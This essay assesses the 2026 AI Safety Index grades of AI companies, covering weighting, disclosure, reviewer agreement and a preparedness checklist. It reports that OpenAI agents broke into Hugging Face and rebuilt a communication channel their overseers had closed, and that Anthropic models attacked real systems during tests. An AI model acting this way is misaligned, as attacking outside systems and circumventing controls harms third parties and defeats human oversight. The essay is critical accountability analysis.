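The leaders earned their C+ in risk assessment by documenting real tests. Two reviewers thought OpenAI had covered the widest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests of automated research and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. But the panel found that none of the nine companies had run an uplift trial on the flagship model being graded. The sheets also record no independent review of any company's evaluations of those models. METR's March review of Anthropic's risk report covered Opus 4.6 rather than the model being graded.

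Reviewers also questioned how independent the outside testers were. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay at least some of them, and each company decides what its own model documentation says about their findings. Both say payment never depends on the results. One reviewer criticized companies more broadly for using an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and not explaining how they choose which risks to test.

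For existential safety, the institute found no explicit strategy at any company for controlling human-level AI, and no public plan that quantified the risk of failure. The three leaders scored above the others only because they had done more research and given outsiders more support. The institute counted 46 relevant publications since 2023 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI, compared with nine from Meta, four from Alibaba Cloud and none from the rest. Reviewers still graded OpenAI above Google DeepMind, so the grades did not depend on publication counts alone.

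One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention." The second objection seems too dismissive, since a company that detects a dangerous goal in a model can decline to use the model. But the company needs to decide in advance what it will do when it finds such a goal.

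The two grades are compatible because a company can test today's model fairly well and still have no plan for a much more capable one. The standard for existential safety is also very high. An A requires "quantitative safeguards", and nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance of losing control of a future system. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes the reviewer Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, as wanting proof that this chance is below one in a hundred million per year. Russell says companies admit it could be one in ten, which is ten million times higher. Every company fails by that standard, and the grades mainly show how far the industry is from meeting it.

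### How much the weights matter

Someone worried mainly about catastrophe might want existential safety to count for more than one-sixth of the overall score. If it counted for half and the other five domains shared the rest equally, Anthropic would score 2.05. That is the average of its 1.3 (a D+) in existential safety and its 2.8 across the other five domains, where its grades are C+, B-, B-, B and B+.

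| Company | Published score | Equal weights, from letters | Existential safety counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.05 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.78 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.57 |

The last two columns are recalculated from rounded letter grades because the institute's scorecard gives no exact numbers for each domain, so the fair comparison is between those two columns. Anthropic's score falls by 0.50 and OpenAI's by 0.32, which shrinks Anthropic's lead from 0.45 to 0.27. The two companies tie at 1.8 if only risk assessment and existential safety count, so Anthropic's lead comes from the other four domains.

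xAI moves in the other direction. It ranks seventh overall, but on risk assessment and existential safety alone it comes fifth, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Its fall since the winter was mostly about other subjects. By the letters, about three-quarters of the drop came from governance and information sharing.

The best weights depend on what the grade is for. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends the index for judging how a supplier is governed, but warns that the index's scores do not certify how safely a model performs. A business choosing a supplier has good reason to care about privacy, but someone judging preparedness for a catastrophe should give it little weight, because strong privacy rules do not make up for having no plan to control a dangerous model.

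### Other ratings

The nonprofit SaferAI rates companies' published safety frameworks by the standards of risk management. It looks at four things:

- **Risk identification** covers how the company searches for dangers, for example through red-teaming and threat models.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers whether it turns the level of risk it will accept into measurable thresholds.
- **Risk treatment** covers its safeguards and how it monitors them.
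- **Risk governance** covers who is responsible, who oversees them and what the company discloses.

SaferAI's ratings measure the quality of a company's promises, while the index's risk assessment domain measures what the company has done, and the two can differ greatly. Reviewers complain that most companies lack numerical thresholds. xAI's framework has them for a few risks, but it names nobody with the authority to act when a model crosses one, so the index's panel considered them "effectively non-binding" and gave the framework a D.

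The two ratings are not independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's four headings as its indicators for safety frameworks, and SaferAI supplied some of the evidence, although the institute's own panel assigned the grades. Agreement between their rankings of the frameworks would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement between groups that had collected their evidence separately.

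The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman has run AI Lab Watch, which evaluates what companies do to avert catastrophic risks, and AI Safety Claims, which examines what they say about their models' safety. According to the institute's list of related work, both were last updated in September 2025, before most of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in 2023 and again in 2024, measures only how much developers disclose. Disclosure is easier to check than safety, since anyone can see whether a company has published a document. This narrower focus also avoids a problem with the AI Safety Index, whose grades combine disclosure and safety in a way readers cannot easily separate.

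### Do companies get credit for safety or for disclosure?

The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor practices or has good ones but discloses little about them. It has to assume that official reports are true. Theft of a company's model weights would defeat most other safeguards, but the institute cannot grade how well companies protect their weights because they rarely disclose enough.

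Disclosure has changed the rankings. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind partly by publishing its whistleblowing policy and sharing information for the index, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*. In 2026 Meta answered the survey, which it had not done in the winter, and rose from sixth to fourth. xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. The survey may not explain either change, since Meta had also published a fuller framework and more test results, and reviewers criticized xAI for its chatbot's reported mass production of sexual images of minors.

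Disclosure is worth rewarding because outsiders cannot hold a company to a threshold they have never seen, and other developers cannot copy a secret safeguard. But the Future of Life Institute presents its recommendations as ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some would require a real change, such as ending OpenAI executives' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, but others, such as publicizing a policy, could raise a score without making the company better prepared.

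Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes open models, which is partly right. Indicators such as monitoring of internal use suit companies that control access to their models. The panel also failed three companies on existential safety even though the staff had described their open weights as giving researchers deep access. But a company that releases its weights can still test for dangerous capabilities and publish the results. Mistral got an F in risk assessment because its documentation lacked such tests, which matter more when a model can't be withdrawn after release.

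Companies in China may also have less reason to publish voluntary commitments, because regulators there set more of the rules. The institute therefore gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law and standards. The summary adds context but cannot show whether a company ran a test it did not publish.

### Do the reviewers agree?

The institute keeps individual grades confidential and does not say how many reviewers graded each domain. If five reviewers graded OpenAI's governance and one changed a C to a B, the domain score would rise by 0.2 and the overall score by 0.03, enough to restore OpenAI's C+. Readers can therefore learn very little about a company from small changes between editions.

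The reviewers disagreed somewhat about how to treat missing evidence. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported retaliation against whistleblowers. A reviewer who treats missing evidence as failure can grade a company quite differently from one who treats it as neutral.

The institute's summary also does not always match its evidence. It praises Meta for bug bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", but the grading sheet describes a program restricted to privacy and security. The institute says that letting experts set their own weights makes grades less consistent but allows for expert judgment. It could still let experts choose their weights and publish the range of their grades in each domain without naming them.

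### The institute's advocacy

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the issues it grades. In March 2023 it published a letter calling for a six-month pause in frontier AI development (Axios, *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds*, 2025). It later recruited public figures to sign a statement against work that could lead to superintelligence (Kulp, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, 2025). According to Axios, several members of its panel share its serious concerns about advanced AI.

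The index's ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company has endorsed the superintelligence statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, going from an F to an A on both would raise a company's overall score by 0.13. That is more than the gap between Google DeepMind's two most recent scores, but too little to change the order of the top four.

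The advocacy could also make the grades harsher. A panel less worried about superintelligence might have given the leaders a C for existential safety, although it would probably still have ranked them above companies with no published strategy or research. The rankings for existential safety are therefore more trustworthy than the letter grades. The institute replies that it chooses reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, leaves the scoring to them, and applies the same search rules to every company. It also publishes the evidence, so skeptical readers can grade the companies themselves.

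The companies have mostly answered in general terms, and none of the statements quoted here identifies a mistake in the grading. After the winter edition, OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it tests its models rigorously, internally and with independent experts. Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety "at pace with capabilities", according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what seemed to be an automated message.

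Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and pointed to how many now answer it. This is evidence that companies care about their grades, but it doesn't show whether they have become safer.

### Comparing the grades with later incidents

A useful grade should help predict what happens next. The institute's staff stopped collecting evidence on June 3. OpenAI had the highest score for risk assessment, but in July its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic, which ranked first overall, later disclosed that its models had attacked real systems during tests and that its biological filters had been off for contractors.

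These cases do not show that the ranking was backward. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the most capable models, so their failures can be more serious. Both also investigated and published what they found. A company that keeps no records of its agents' behavior would have fewer incidents to report, so grading companies by how many incidents they disclose would reward poor monitoring.

The Anthropic case shows a limit of grading from public documents. The gap in the company's filters ended in April 2026, before the June cutoff for evidence, but the public didn't learn of it until August, so no reviewer could have taken it into account.

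The panel's written advice was more useful than its grades. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before using a model widely inside the company. It also warned that companies across the industry were paying too little attention to these risks. The July attack came from models that OpenAI was testing internally. The advice did not predict that attack, but it directed attention to risks inside the company, which a C+ could not do.

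Reviewers could test the index by writing down which failures they expect at each company over the next year and how likely each one is. Later editions could report how often the predictions were right. Testing the index just by comparing grades with incidents would take much longer, since only a few companies have models of similar ability.

### A checklist for judging preparedness

Each question below concerns something outsiders can observe, or could if the company published it. The answers should not be averaged into a score, because a single serious failure can cause a disaster.

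| Question | Evidence to look for | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company set its threshold before it saw the results? | Dated versions of its policy | Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new weapons in May, when its models might have met the old one |
| Did outsiders test the model at full ability before staff used it widely? | The version tested, the tools and access provided, and the dates | Meta's outside tests of Muse Spark finished before broad internal use, but OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 did not |
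| Who can stop a release, and who can overrule them? | A named person or group with written powers | OpenAI's leadership can reject its Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| Do the safeguards work on every route to the model? | Results of harmless test requests sent through each route | Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors until April |
| How quickly does the company notice a failure? | The time between an incident and its discovery | Anthropic found a January incident in August |
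| Does a warning lead to a lasting fix? | Later tests of the same weakness | OpenAI closed its agents' communication channel, and they rebuilt it within days |
| Can outside evaluators publish bad news? | Their contracts, funding and rights over redactions | Anthropic can require redactions from METR's embedded team but cannot veto its findings |

If a company publishes nothing on one of these points, the answer is "unknown", which is a reason to ask the company for the evidence. A regulator that can demand the evidence should do so before the next model is ready.
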